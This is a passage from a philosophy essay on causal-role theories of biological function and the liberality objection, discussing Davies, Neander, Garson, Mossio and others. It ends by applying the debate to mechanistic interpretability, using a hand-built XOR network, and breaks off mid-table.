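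Even if levels depend on the question, this should not trouble Craver much, because he already says that levels exist only within a particular mechanism. On his view, it makes no sense to ask whether the hippocampus is at a higher level than the filtering units of the kidney. A brain cell may belong to some of the hippocampus's mechanisms and not to others. The boundaries of a system also depend on the mechanism. The chest wall belongs to the mechanism by which a doctor hears a failing heart, but not to the one that delivers oxygen.

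Craver can't use the hierarchy to justify the choice of the capacity at its top. Dewhurst and Isaac note that he sometimes extends perspectivalism to mechanisms, and sometimes writes as if mechanisms had a single organisation on which we merely take different perspectives. The second view is more attractive to anyone who hopes that which capacity comes first is a fact about nature. But the causal relations in a body connect the heart's contraction to the movement of blood, the sound in the stethoscope and the wear on an artery, and none of these relations marks one result as what the heart is for. Dewhurst and Isaac disagreed in 2020 about what to conclude. One gave up strict levels and kept perspectivalism, while the other resumed the search for functions that don't depend on anyone's perspective.

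## Davies: only hierarchical systems have functional parts

Davies had already defended functions of that kind in *Norms of Nature* (2001), where he argues that Cummins's theory, suitably restricted, is the only true theory of functions. He agrees with the substance of Cummins's three measures of explanatory interest but thinks, much as Craver does, that the first two are too vague to settle every case. So he drops the comparison between capacities and instead requires the containing system to be hierarchical, meaning that it exercises a capacity at one level because of organised capacities at a lower level.

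### The conditions

Put together, and in the same symbols as before, Davies's account comes to roughly this. A part x of a system s has the function of φ-ing, relative to s's capacity to ψ, if and only if:

1. s is hierarchical: it has at least two levels of organisation, and the capacities at one give rise to those at the next;
2. ψ is a systemic capacity of s, and not just any effect that s happens to have;
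3. x is a component at a lower level of s, and its φ-ing contributes to the exercise of ψ;
4. there is a mechanism, which an analyst should be able to specify, by which the components produce ψ.

An assembly line meets the first condition because it makes its product only through the organised work of the people on it. A worker's ability to whistle on the job is a mere capacity, since it contributes little or nothing to anything more general that the line can do.

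The first condition rules out anything without a lower level. As far as physicists know, an electron has no parts, so nobody can explain its capacity to repel other electrons by what its parts do. But the condition doesn't obviously rule out much else.

### A fact about the system

Davies's condition applies to the system itself, whereas Cummins's measures apply to explanations and Craver's hierarchy stops where researchers stop asking questions. Davies requires a system to have an organised lower level before its parts can have functions, even if somebody wants to explain what the system does. Parts of a system that meets this condition may therefore have functions that nobody will ever discover.

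Davies holds to this in his 2014 review, where he discusses a theory of artefacts by Pieter Vermaas and Wybo Houkes. On their theory, a hammer has its function only relative to a plan for using hammers and a justified belief that they work. Davies replies that a whole community can justifiably believe something false. For example, scientific trials sometimes lead doctors to believe that a procedure does something it doesn't do. In his view, the procedure then lacks that function, and Vermaas and Houkes have explained only why people attribute it.

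Garson lists Davies among the philosophers who make functions depend on what interests an investigator. This fits part of Davies's theory, which leaves people free to analyse any capacity that meets his conditions. But Davies denies that being relative to a capacity makes a function depend on minds. He adds that selected-effect functions are relative too, since selection favours a trait only in a particular environment.

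Davies's realism prevents him from using Garson's defence of Cummins against the liberality objection. Garson says that functional analysis is a style of explanation, so complaining that it applies too widely is like complaining that conceptual analysis applies to any concept. Garson grants that the objection would be a good one if function statements were supposed to pick out a special type of system. Davies does want them to apply only to a special type of system, so his account depends heavily on which systems turn out to be hierarchical.

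### Clouds, planets and salt

Davies answers the example of clouds by saying that the water cycle is "a mere cycle", in which water just changes its form, rather than a hierarchical system. Ed Brandon, who reviewed the book in 2001, reports that Davies compares the water cycle to the seasons and contrasts both with the menstrual cycle, which is hierarchical.

The seasons seem to be a mere cycle. Spring follows winter, but winter isn't a component that helps bring spring about. Both result from the earth's tilt as it travels round the sun. In the menstrual cycle, by contrast, organs act on one another. The pituitary gland releases hormones that make an egg ripen in an ovary. The ovary releases other hormones, which thicken the lining of the womb and affect the pituitary. Each organ can do this because of what its cells can do.

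The water cycle is more like the seasons if it is described only as water turning from liquid to vapour and back, because it then has stages but no components. But it can also be described in terms of the sea, winds, clouds and rivers, which all exist at the same time. The sea gives off vapour, the winds carry it inland, the clouds release it as rain and the rivers return it to the sea. Together they keep the soil of a continent moist, which none of them could do alone. Described this way, the water cycle seems to meet Davies's definition.

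A defender could say that the menstrual cycle is organised in a stronger sense because it regulates itself. However, requiring self-regulation would exclude a simple assembly line, which runs the same way whatever it produces. It would also admit the carbon–silicate cycle, which regulates the earth's temperature. It is hard to find a sense of "organised" that gives Davies the results he wants without assuming from the start that clouds have no functions.

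Davies relies more on his condition in the case of Uranus. Uranus's gravity slightly disturbs Neptune's orbit, but he denies that this is a function of Uranus, because the solar system lacks the right sort of hierarchy. One planet affects another, but nobody has named a capacity of the whole solar system to which the disturbance contributes. The disturbance is therefore not a function by the third condition, and we can reach this verdict without first deciding what to say about planets.

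This deals only with the example as it stands, since other bodies in space are organised in a way that matters. Jupiter's moon Io completes almost exactly four orbits, and Europa two, for each orbit of Ganymede. Europa therefore keeps tugging on Io at the same point in Io's orbit, which prevents the orbit from becoming circular. As Io moves nearer to Jupiter and further away, Jupiter's gravity flexes it, and the resulting heat powers hundreds of volcanoes. Europa therefore seems to have the function of tugging on Io, relative to this system's capacity to keep Io hot.

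Davies accepts functions in a much simpler system, saying that we can analyse salt's capacity to dissolve in water by the functions of the molecules involved. Water molecules have weakly charged ends, which pull the charged particles of sodium and chlorine out of the crystal, so pulling them out would be a function of the water molecules. Davies regards this system as hierarchical "in some minimal sense". But if a glass of salty water is organised enough for its parts to have functions, it isn't clear what the water cycle lacks. Cummins, who treats this as a matter of degree, could at least have said that organisation matters too little here for talk of functions to make much sense. Davies instead sets a condition that a system either meets or doesn't, and he counts the dissolving salt as meeting it.

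Davies admits that his restriction still leaves functions widespread, partly because hierarchical systems are widespread. Even simple natural objects consist of molecules that give rise to their higher-level capacities. "Some may take this as an objection, but I do not," he writes.

Reviewers differed over how much the restriction achieves. Glenn Parsons credits Davies with showing how his constraints eliminate each of the counterexamples he considers. Brandon says only that they may separate functions from mere effects in some cases. He concludes that Davies has to accept more functions than ordinary people would, because so much of the world is hierarchical. Brandon's verdict seems better, because even if Davies is right about clouds, Millikan could have made the same complaint about salt, and Davies would have had to agree that the parts of salt have functions.

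### Silent capillaries

The body and the circulatory system are both hierarchical, so requiring systems to be hierarchical can't exclude heart sounds. Davies relies here on his second condition, that an effect of a system is a systemic capacity only if it comes from the system as a whole. The capillaries presumably make no sound, so Davies concludes that making sound is not a capacity of the circulatory system. He attributes it instead to a small aggregate within that system, made up of the parts that do make sound, namely the heart, the arteries and the blood.

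This argument fails because a part can contribute to a sound without making it. The capillaries don't pump, but they contribute to the circulation by letting blood through to the veins. They contribute to the heart sounds in the same way, because if no blood got through them, the heart would soon have nothing to pump and the valves would stop snapping shut. Shahmohammadi and colleagues took the pressures in their model of the sounds from a simulation of the whole circulation. By Davies's own standard of contribution, then, silent parts can belong to a system that makes noise. The noisy parts aren't just an aggregate either, because the rhythm of the heartbeat fails all of Wimsatt's tests for aggregates.

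Suppose, though, that some part of the circulatory system contributes nothing to the sounds. We can then define a system that leaves it out. For any effect ψ that organised parts produce, let S(ψ) be the set of all the parts that contribute to ψ. Every member of S(ψ) contributes to ψ by definition, so ψ will always count as a capacity of the whole of S(ψ), and the parts will have functions relative to it. Davies's condition therefore prevents someone from saying that a heart valve has the function of setting blood vibrating in the circulatory system, but not from saying that it has this function in the system of parts that contribute to heart sounds.

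Davies can't easily dismiss the heart-sound system as an invention, because he identifies the circulatory system in the same way, by which parts contribute to circulating the blood. Cummins similarly wrote in a footnote that something counts as part of the nervous system because its capacities help to explain how an animal responds to stimuli, coordinates its movements and so on.

Davies could avoid this by using boundaries that anatomists draw on other grounds, such as an organ's shape and position. But then his requirement would be too strict. A hand can pinch a needle between the thumb and forefinger without the little finger. If every part had to contribute, pinching would not be a systemic capacity of the hand, and the thumb would have no function relative to pinching. To restore the thumb's function, Davies would have to treat the thumb and forefinger as a separate system, and the critic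 can do the same with the parts that make the heart sounds.

Davies also says that making noise would be a function of the heart if the noise contributed to some higher capacity. Heart sounds would then have a function when they help a doctor with a stethoscope make a diagnosis, as they do on Craver's account. Requiring the higher capacity to be one such as staying alive would exclude most heart sounds while still counting the transport of blood as a function. However, nothing about a hierarchy favors staying alive over dying of heart failure. Davies would have to add that functions serve life, but he wants a theory without purposes.

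Davies is prepared to accept at least one harmful function. The male narwhal has a long, unwieldy tusk, which selection presumably favoured because it attracted mates. Replying to an objection from the philosopher Mohan Matthen, Davies admits that on one analysis the tusk has the function of preventing the animal from moving quickly. He suggests that this function may really concern the population. If males with especially large tusks lose fights over mates, their losses would help explain how the population reaches an equilibrium.

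### A population as the containing system

Davies also uses populations to argue against the selected-effect theory. In *The Nature of Natural Norms* (2000), and again in the book, he argues that selected-effect functions are causal-role functions of a particular kind. The argument runs as follows:

1. A population is a system, and one of its capacities is to evolve over a period of time.
2. If it evolved by natural selection, it contained organisms with some trait that made them reproduce more, and organisms without that trait.
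3. The difference between their rates of reproduction is how the population changed, so these two groups are the components that explain its capacity to evolve.
4. We can then look inside the successful organisms for the capacities that made them successful, such as running speed, and inside those for the contributions of the circulatory system and the heart.
5. So whatever a part did that selection favoured was a contribution to a capacity of a containing system, which is what a causal-role function is.

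Imagine a population of hares in which half have hearts that pump more blood with each beat, so that they more often outrun foxes. Let p be the share of hares with these hearts, and let w₁ and w₀ be the average number of offspring that hares with and without them leave. If offspring inherit their parents' type of heart, the share in the next generation is

p′ = pw₁ / (pw₁ + (1 − p)w₀)

With p = 0.5, w₁ = 1.2 and w₀ = 1, the share rises to about 55 per cent in one generation and about 86 per cent in ten. Relative to the population's capacity to change in this way, a function of the strong heart is to pump more blood. Selected-effect theorists would give it the same function.

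If the argument works, selection is not a rival way of distinguishing functions from mere effects. Someone who says that hearts have the function of pumping because selection favoured it has taken a past population as the system and its evolution as the capacity. Davies concludes that the selected-effect theory is redundant. He adds that calling causal-role functions ahistorical is misleading, because we can analyse what a system did in the past as well as what it can do now.

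He also argues that there are functions without selection. Suppose chance events cancel out the advantage of fast hares for several generations, as when floods happen to drown more of them. The population stays the same, and we can explain its capacity to stay the same by finding the components responsible. These components have functions relative to that capacity, although selection changed nothing. Ecologists face a related problem. *Why the liberality criterion is dysfunctional for theories of ecological function* (2025) notes that many philosophers of ecology reject the selected-effect theory for whole ecosystems, because the adaptive traits of organisms are not obviously directed at how an ecosystem functions.

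However, Davies probably cannot count a population as hierarchical while denying that the water cycle is. In the simplest case, the hares breed independently of one another, and the share with strong hearts would change in the same way if they lived in separate fields. That change depends on how many hares there are of each type and how fast they reproduce, and hardly at all on how they are arranged. Real hares may compete for food, which gives the population some organisation, but the parts of the water cycle interact at least as much. A standard of organisation strict enough to exclude clouds would therefore exclude populations too.

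The analysis also produces functions that no selected-effect theorist would accept. The population changes because one group of hares reproduces more than the other, so the weak hearts of the slower hares also help to explain the change. Relative to the population's capacity to evolve, letting foxes catch the slower hares would be a function of their weak hearts. Davies says that to find the functions of the parts that contributed positively, we should look inside the successful group. That recovers the selected effects, but only by picking them out from a larger set of causal-role functions.

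Parsons objects more generally that even if every selected-effect function is also a causal-role function, biologists may still need both notions, so Davies's argument alone doesn't justify giving up the selected-effect theory. Davies has to rely on his other arguments, that the theory conflicts with a scientific view of nature and can't account for malfunction.

The overlap is also useful to critics of liberality. If selected effects are some of the causal-role functions, a theorist can keep Cummins's definition but count only the selected effects as functions. Pumping blood would then be a function of the heart, but making a noise would not.

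## Restricting functions by goals, selection or ancestry

Past selection is one thing that could settle which effects count as functions. Other philosophers have appealed to an organism's goals, its ancestors, or the way it keeps itself in existence. Most of them keep Cummins's idea that a part has its function because of what it contributes to a larger system, but don't let inquirers choose any capacity they like.

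### The organism's goals

Christopher Boorse proposed in the 1970s that a part's functions are its contributions to the goals of the system that contains it, which for an organism are survival and reproduction. The heart's pumping keeps an animal alive and its noise normally doesn't, so only pumping is a function of the heart. The theory also excludes the harmful functions that Cummins, Craver and Davies had trouble with. For example, the process by which a heart fails may be elaborate, but it doesn't help the animal survive.

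Cummins had complained that theories of this kind choose an approved effect in advance. Boorse instead took his definition of a goal from cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. Roughly, a system has a goal if it keeps adjusting its behaviour to reach or stay in a certain state when circumstances change. A thermostat does this with room temperature.

This definition still includes some unwanted systems. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, report Mark Bedau's objection that it doesn't separate organisms from physical systems that merely settle into equilibrium. A marble in a bowl, for example, returns to the bottom whichever way someone pushes it. Tugby, in *Teleology*, defends a goal theory and allows that the water and rock cycles might well be goal-directed. Clouds would then have functions, as would volcanoes in the cycle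 that steadies the earth's temperature, so Boorse's theory handles heart sounds better than clouds.

A theorist can exclude clouds by defining function in terms of survival. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed that something has a biological function when it gives a creature a propensity that improves the creature's chances of survival in its natural habitat. Mossio and colleagues, following Peter McLaughlin, reply that almost any effect of a part would help in some possible situation. The sound of a heartbeat, for example, might let rescuers find somebody under a collapsed building. If such a small chance of helping is enough for a function, making noise is again a function of the heart.

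### How regular a contribution has to be

Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, require traits of a given type to contribute regularly to the organism's goals, which for them include development and helping others. Suppose a headache sends someone to a pharmacy just before a bomb destroys her office. The headache saves her life, but saving people from bombs is not a function of headaches, because they don't do it regularly.

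This started an exchange on a philosophy blog in 2024. *Selection is Inescapable*, by Hundertmark, Roloff and Bellazzi, argued for a selected-effect theory and objected, among other things, that "regular" is unclear. Very few sperm fertilise an egg, though that is plainly what sperm are for, whereas the heat that brain cells give off may quite often help to keep an animal warm.

Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Functions*, answered the point about sperm with an argument Piccinini had made earlier with Garson. Let C mean that a part contributes to survival or reproduction on some occasion, and F that it does so by φ-ing. For sperm and fertilisation, P(F) is tiny because a sperm rarely contributes anything, but P(F | C) is close to 1 because a sperm that does contribute almost always does so by fertilising an egg.

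This seems to give the right result for the heart, because a heart that helps someone survive nearly always does so by pumping and hardly ever by being audible. But the test is too strict for parts with a function they rarely perform. Some lizards escape predators by shedding their tails, but a tail usually helps a lizard in other ways, such as by helping it balance, so P(F | C) is low for shedding. Shedding would pass if the test covered only the occasions when a predator has caught the lizard by the tail, but the heart's sounds would also pass if it covered only the occasions when a doctor is listening to a patient's chest.

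Dong and Piccinini also suggested that an effect is regular enough to be a function if natural selection could act on it. They point out that this reverses the selected-effect theory. On their view, selection can favour pumping because it is a function, whereas on the selected-effect theory pumping is a function because selection favoured it.

In a comment on their post, Hundertmark replied that Dong and Piccinini then cannot avoid selection after all. This is only partly right, because they need facts only about what selection could do, not about what it has done. A bigger problem is that selection could act on a great many things, including heart sounds. Doctors listen to the hearts of newborn babies, so if some inherited difference made the signs of a heart defect easier to hear, more of the babies who had it might get treatment and live to have children.

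Hundertmark also asked whether at least one part of a given type must produce an effect for that effect to be a function of the type. If none has to, releasing mature eggs would be a function of the womb, since a womb that did so would help its owner to reproduce. If at least one must, a disease that stopped every part of that type from working would abolish the function. The natural answer is that some parts of the type must have produced the effect at some time, but this makes function depend a little on history, which the theory was supposed to avoid.

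In *Function Drives Structural Development*, Piccinini finds evidence for goals in the way organisms repair themselves. After a skin graft, cells on both sides of the join release chemical signals, such as the growth factor VEGF. Capillaries in the graft connect with those around it, and new ones grow until blood circulates through the whole area. The new connections can make the pressure too high, and further adjustments bring it down. A causal-role theorist can list circulation and high pressure as effects of the new vessels, but cannot explain why the body restores circulation and lowers the pressure.

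This is a good reason to think that something besides our interests distinguishes circulation from its side effects. But tumours also release VEGF and so acquire the blood vessels that feed them, and their growth doesn't serve the organism. We can't discover an organism's goals just by seeing what its cells build, because we would first have to know which growths were healthy.

### Past selection

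Neander avoids the question of how much help is enough by looking at what happened in the past. She defines a part's function as whatever parts of its type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and so caused natural selection to favour the genes behind the part. Throbbing isn't a function of hearts, and causing paralysis isn't a function of receptors, because selection didn't favour them for those effects, and clouds have no functions because they have no genes. No other restriction deals so neatly with all the standard counterexamples.

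The drawback of requiring a history of selection is that a new trait has no function, however useful it is. Dong and Piccinini imagine a mutation that enables a bacterium to digest a new type of sugar. It helps the bacterium at once, but selection hasn't yet had time to favour it. They also mention bacteria that acquire a gene for antibiotic resistance from other bacteria. Hundertmark correctly answers that such a gene already has a history of selection, but the new mutation has none, so Neander has to call its first effects lucky benefits. That is odd, although bacteria reproduce so fast that selection would soon give the trait a function.

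Mossio and colleagues object that, on a theory like Neander's, we learn nothing about how the present organism works from being told a part's function, because a trait keeps its function even if it stopped doing anything useful long ago. Godfrey-Smith's remedy is to count only the effects that explain why selection has maintained the trait recently. This excludes most useless leftovers but causes a problem for traits that don't vary, because selection can't have maintained a trait recently if no recent member of the species lacked it or had a worse version. Hearts, at least, avoid this problem because mutation keeps producing worse versions.

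Garson has also widened the theory, so that a trait's function is an activity that contributed to its differential reproduction or retention within a population. Synapses, the connections between brain cells, don't reproduce, but a developing brain makes more of them than it keeps, and whether a synapse survives depends partly on what it does. If one synapse outlasts its competitors because it passes on a useful signal, then passing on that signal is its function, even if no ancestor had a synapse quite like it. Learning can therefore create new functions, and perhaps training an artificial network can too.

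The words "within a population" keep Garson's account from being too liberal. Hard rocks on a beach last longer than soft ones because they resist the waves, but few people would say that resisting waves is their function. Garson requires the members of a population to affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. Synapses do this when they compete for space on the same cell, but the erosion of a soft rock usually doesn't help the hard rock beside it last longer.

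Harmful effects are harder to exclude from this version than from Neander's. Someone with a phobia of dogs feels relief whenever she avoids one, and the relief may strengthen the brain connections that made her avoid it. If those connections outlast others for this reason, their function is to produce avoidance, even though avoidance may seriously harm her. Garson could accept this, since he accepts that a tumour's resistance to treatment has a function for the tumour but not for the patient. But the theory would then no longer guarantee that the functions of a person's parts are good for the person.

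### Ancestry without selection

Biologists often know what a part did in an animal's ancestors without knowing whether selection favoured it for doing so. Predrag Šustar's *Neo-Functional Analysis* (2007) proposes restricting causal-role functions by phylogeny, the pattern of descent that connects species. The simplest restriction of this kind would keep Cummins's definition and add that a part must descend from parts that made the same contribution in ancestral organisms. An anatomist could establish this by comparing homologous parts.

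Such a condition excludes clouds, which have no ancestors in the relevant sense, and a bit of dirt that acts as a valve. It also excludes the heart's contribution to medical diagnosis, because animals had hearts for hundreds of millions of years before there were doctors.

However, the ancestry restriction doesn't exclude what the valves contribute to the heart sounds. Our mammalian ancestors' heart valves also set blood vibrating when they closed, so someone who analyses how the heart produces its double beat can still count this contribution as a function of the valves. Animals inherit the side effects of a part along with its useful effects, and they can inherit a liability to disease in the same way. The restriction therefore excludes accidents and novelties but not regular side effects. A theorist could add that the ancestral contribution must have helped the animals to survive, but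 then that requirement, much more than ancestry, would exclude the sounds.

### Parts that help to keep themselves in existence

A candle flame vaporises wax, keeps the temperature high enough for burning and draws in fresh air. If it stopped doing these things, it would go out. Mossio and colleagues call this kind of circular dependence organisational closure. They think it gives a system a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's interests, because the system must behave in certain ways to continue existing.

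Closure isn't enough for functions, in their view, because everything in a flame contributes to the same single pattern. A living cell makes several structures that contribute in different ways. Its membrane keeps chemicals concentrated inside it, for example, and its DNA acts as a template for proteins. On their definition, a trait has a function in a system if and only if:

1. the trait contributes to maintaining the system's organisation;
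2. that organisation helps to produce and maintain the trait;
3. the system produces distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart meets all three conditions because it circulates the blood that keeps the body alive, and the body keeps the heart alive. Oxygen fails the second condition, since the human body doesn't make it. Mossio and colleagues therefore call oxygen useful rather than functional.

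They use the third condition to exclude the water cycle, but it is no clearer here than it was for Davies that the cycle is excluded, because clouds and rivers are distinct structures that the cycle produces, and each does something different to keep it going.

The definition doesn't completely exclude heart sounds either. Mossio and colleagues distinguish regimes of self-maintenance, which are different ways in which members of the same class can stay in existence. A part's primary function is its contribution in the most basic regime. Pumping is the heart's primary function, but making a noise might be a secondary function in a more complex regime that includes medicine, just as supporting glasses might be a secondary function of the nose. This is a sensible way to describe the difference between pumping and noise-making, but it makes the difference one of rank, while critics of Cummins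 wanted a difference between a function and a mere effect. The ranking also depends on how one defines the class of systems, as Mossio and colleagues acknowledge.

Salmon are a problem here, as they were for Hempel, because their sex organs do nothing to maintain the individual fish. Mossio and colleagues suggest that reproductive parts have their functions in a larger self-maintaining system, such as a series of generations, which individuals keep going and which produces new individuals. They admit that nobody has yet worked out a theory of such systems.

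Garson argues that organisational accounts face a liberality objection of their own. They let a trait acquire a function by contributing to an organised system and thereby to its own persistence, which he thinks is too easy. A headache that makes someone leave a doomed office seems to qualify, since it keeps her alive, her body produced it, and her body has distinct parts. Mossio and colleagues can't object that such rescues are rare, because they hold that the frequency of a contribution is irrelevant to its functional status.

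Their account does suggest a reply. A trait is subject to closure only if a whole regime of self-maintenance depends on it, and nobody lives in a way that depends on having headaches, even if a headache once leads to a lucky escape. A lasting condition is more difficult to exclude. Somebody with a severe fear of open spaces may arrange her whole life around staying indoors, which may protect her from traffic and infection. The fear then helps to maintain a particular way of staying alive, and her body maintains the fear. Mossio and colleagues need a reason to exclude the fear other than that she would survive equally well without it, because they allow functions that people could survive without, such as those of the eyes.

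### Parts that can't do what they are for

Tugby requires a theory of function to distinguish normal functions from accidental ones, and malfunction from the mere absence of a function. He states both demands as one requirement, and selected-effect theorists often claim to meet both with one definition. But the demands come from nearly opposite complaints about Cummins's account. The liberality objection is that it assigns parts functions they don't have, while the malfunction charge is that it fails to assign functions to parts that do have them, such as a heart too damaged to pump.

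A theorist can fix either problem without fixing the other. If we add to Cummins's definition only that the capacity of the whole must help the organism survive, making sounds no longer counts as a function of the heart, but the damaged heart still has no function. If we instead give every heart the functions that hearts typically have, the damaged heart can malfunction, but so can a healthy heart that makes too little noise, relative to an analysis of circulatory noise.

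Neander's definition solves both problems because it counts only effects that selection favoured and assigns those effects to every part of the type, including parts that can't produce them. Malfunction is possible because functions belong to types, and a theorist can assign functions to types without appealing to history.

Critics of Dong and Piccinini imagined a pandemic of pneumonia in which most people's lungs no longer supplied the blood with oxygen. Lungs would then no longer contribute regularly to survival, so a goal theorist would seemingly have to say that they had lost their function. Dong and Piccinini reply that a trait's function is what it does when it does contribute, and that we find this out by observing healthy lungs under appropriate conditions. Their account must also allow a part to stop working without malfunctioning. Digestion slows down during hard exercise because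 the muscles need the blood, and nothing has gone wrong with the stomach. The reply is plausible, but it would be circular if "appropriate conditions" just meant the conditions under which lungs and stomachs perform their functions.

### Davies on expectations and types

Davies accepts that a part can't malfunction on his theory, and denies that this is a defect. In *Norms of Nature*, he explains our talk of malfunction much as David Hume explained our idea of a necessary connection between cause and effect, which Hume thought comes from our habit of expecting one to follow the other. We have seen many hearts pump, so we expect the next one to pump, and when it doesn't we say that it is malfunctioning, though on Davies's view it only lacks a capacity that most hearts have.

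But malfunctioning is different from failing to do what we expect. After several years of the imaginary pandemic, doctors would expect most lungs to work badly, but would still say that those lungs were malfunctioning. We also expect dark clouds to bring rain, but nobody thinks a dark cloud has malfunctioned if it passes over without raining. Davies could appeal to a more specific kind of expectation, but he doesn't develop the explanation in detail. Parsons finds this disappointing because Hume's account of causation met well-known objections, so a similar account of malfunction would need careful defence.

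Davies also argues that selected-effect theories can't account for malfunction either:

1. A part can malfunction only if it has a function.
2. On a selected-effect theory, a heart has the function of pumping only if it belongs to the type that selection favoured for pumping.
3. What distinguishes that type from others is the property that selection favoured, which is pumping.
4. A heart that can't pump lacks this property, so it doesn't belong to the type.
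5. So it doesn't have the function of pumping, and it can't malfunction.

Parsons accepts that the third step is plausible but denies that the fourth follows from it, because a theory may use a property to pick out a type without requiring every member to have it. For selection to have favoured hearts because they pumped, many hearts must have pumped and so helped their owners survive, but not all need have. This seems right, and a selected-effect theorist can add that a malformed heart counts as a heart because of its descent, even if it cannot pump. The selected-effect theory therefore keeps its advantage over Davies's on this point.

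### Malfunction as a reduced capacity

The other way to defend causal-role theories is to deny that a malfunctioning part lacks the capacity. Dong and Piccinini welcome Brandon Conley's 2023 account, which does this. Conley starts from the fact that "can pump" leaves the conditions unspecified. A doctor may say that a failing heart can't pump efficiently, and then that it can with medication. The two statements are consistent because the first is about normal conditions and the second is about treatment.

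Conley compares this to two otherwise identical rockets, only one of which has fuel. An engineer who plans to fill the empty rocket in the morning may say that it can be launched. If a villain runs towards the launch button that night, the engineer may be relieved that it can't. Whether she treats fuel as something that can be added later, or as something the rocket must already have to be capable of launching, depends on what she is trying to find out.

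More formally, every capacity D has a set B(D) of conditions that must already hold for something to have it, and a set T(D) of conditions that trigger it. Two capacities to do the same thing belong to the same family if

T(D₁) ∪ B(D₁) = T(D₂) ∪ B(D₂)

This means that the same conditions are necessary for both capacities, though one may require more of them as triggers. D₁ is a lesser capacity than D₂ if T(D₁) contains everything in T(D₂) and something else. A part malfunctions if its greatest capacity in the family is less than some standard capacity D*.

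A healthy heart is already strong enough for the blood pressure it works against, so it needs only blood and an electrical signal to pump efficiently. A failing heart also needs treatment to restore its strength relative to that pressure. It therefore has a lesser capacity to pump efficiently, but that capacity still matters to the circulatory system, which likewise needs treatment before it can transport oxygen efficiently. The same analysis explains both the healthy and the failing system, and the failing heart satisfies Cummins's definition even though it falls short of the standard.

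This answers the claim that Cummins's definition makes malfunction impossible. It also explains why a physiologist would want to know about malfunctions, since she can learn from them what would have to change for the whole system to work. But what counts as a malfunction depends heavily on which conditions are on the list. An ostrich could fly if its wings were much larger and its muscles much stronger. If those conditions were on the list, its wings would be malfunctioning, like a canary's broken wing. Conley doesn't say how to choose the standard capacity either, and allows that statistics, selection, a designer's intentions or our own attitudes might settle it in different contexts.

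The account also does not reduce the number of functions. If watering crops is a function of rain clouds, a cloud that doesn't rain may be malfunctioning. Conley replies that he defends Cummins's definition only as a necessary condition, so anyone who dislikes this result can add another condition. A theorist who also required past selection would deny that the cloud has a function or can malfunction, but could still say that every part with a function can perform it under some conditions.

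## How the objection arises for trained networks

So far, most of the disputed functions have belonged to organs, clouds and planets. Researchers also assign functions to the parts of artificial neural networks, which are easier to study than organisms because researchers can read every number inside a network, change any of them and run it again. If the liberality objection arose only because organisms are hard to study, it should cause little trouble for networks.

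An artificial neural network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes on a number based on the sum. In a trained network, an optimisation procedure has adjusted the weights until the outputs fit a body of data. Developers choose the procedure and the data, but they don't choose the weights and usually can't explain why those weights work. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain this.

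### From a behaviour to a component's role

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers divide a network into components, form hypotheses about what each one does, and test them. A component may be a single unit, an attention head (a part of a language model that carries information from one word to another) or a direction, which is a pattern of activity across many units. A full hypothesis covers both what activates the component and what its activity then changes.

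Much of this research starts from one chosen behaviour. A standard task is indirect object identification. In one test sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to somebody, and the model has to supply the name Juana. Researchers intervene on components to see which ones matter. They may ablate a component by setting its activity to zero, or patch it by inserting the activity it had on a different input. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, a model is completing a sentence about the capital of France, and researchers patch a component with its activity from a sentence about the capital of Italy. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the component affects which capital the model names. The experiment doesn't reveal which components make the answer a city, because the answer is a city in both cases. The components and connections that matter to a behaviour make up its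 circuit.

Every term in Cummins's definition has a counterpart here.

| Symbol | In Cummins's definition | In research on indirect objects |
|---|---|---|
| x | the part | an attention head |
| φ | what the part does | copy a name towards the output |
| s | the containing system | the language model |
| ψ | what the containing system does | identify the indirect object |
| A | the analytical account of how it does so | a description of the circuit and of what each part of it does |

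Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, cite Cummins's 1975 paper for the related idea that an internal state often gets its meaning from its causal role in a larger system. But researchers don't usually say that a component's function is relative to an analysis. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, note that earlier studies often refer to "the" circuit for a task, as if there could be only one.

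Choosing x is harder in a network than in anatomy. A heart is easy to tell from a lung, but a network's obvious parts, such as its units and attention heads, often don't correspond to meaningful roles, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes. Ablation also provides less than the definition requires. It can show that a component is causally relevant without showing what its causal role is, a distinction that *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) draws. Still, a researcher who completes all three steps has produced a functional analysis in Cummins's sense.

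### Three functions for one unit

A very small network is enough to raise the liberality objection. Exclusive-or, or XOR, is the rule that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The following network computes it with two hidden units, which are units between the inputs and the output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and y is the output. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. These weights are simple enough to choose by hand, though training could produce a similar network.

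| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Output with h₂ ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose we want to explain how the network computes XOR. The unit h₁ counts how many inputs are 1. This count is the right answer in the first three rows, but in the last row, where both inputs are 1, it is 2 and XOR requires 0. The unit h₂ is active only in that row, and the output subtracts twice its value, which brings the 2 back to 0. Relative to this analysis, the function of h₂ is to cancel h₁'s count when both inputs are 1.

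Now suppose we want to explain how much activity the hidden units produce. Over the four possible inputs, h₁ produces 0 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 units of activity and h₂ produces 1, for a total of 5. Relative to this analysis, h₂ has the function of supplying one fifth of the network's hidden activity. This sounds just as pointless as its counterpart, that the heart has the function of contributing to the circulatory noise. Several of the proposed restrictions would exclude h₂'s function because the total is a plain sum.

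The same unit, h₂, also makes the network fail as an OR gate. OR gives 1 when at least one input is 1, so it differs from XOR only when both inputs are 1. If we read any output above 0.5 as 1, ablating h₂ lowers the network's XOR score and raises its OR score.

| Rule | Correct answers, whole network | Correct answers, h₂ ablated |
|---|---|---|
| XOR | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
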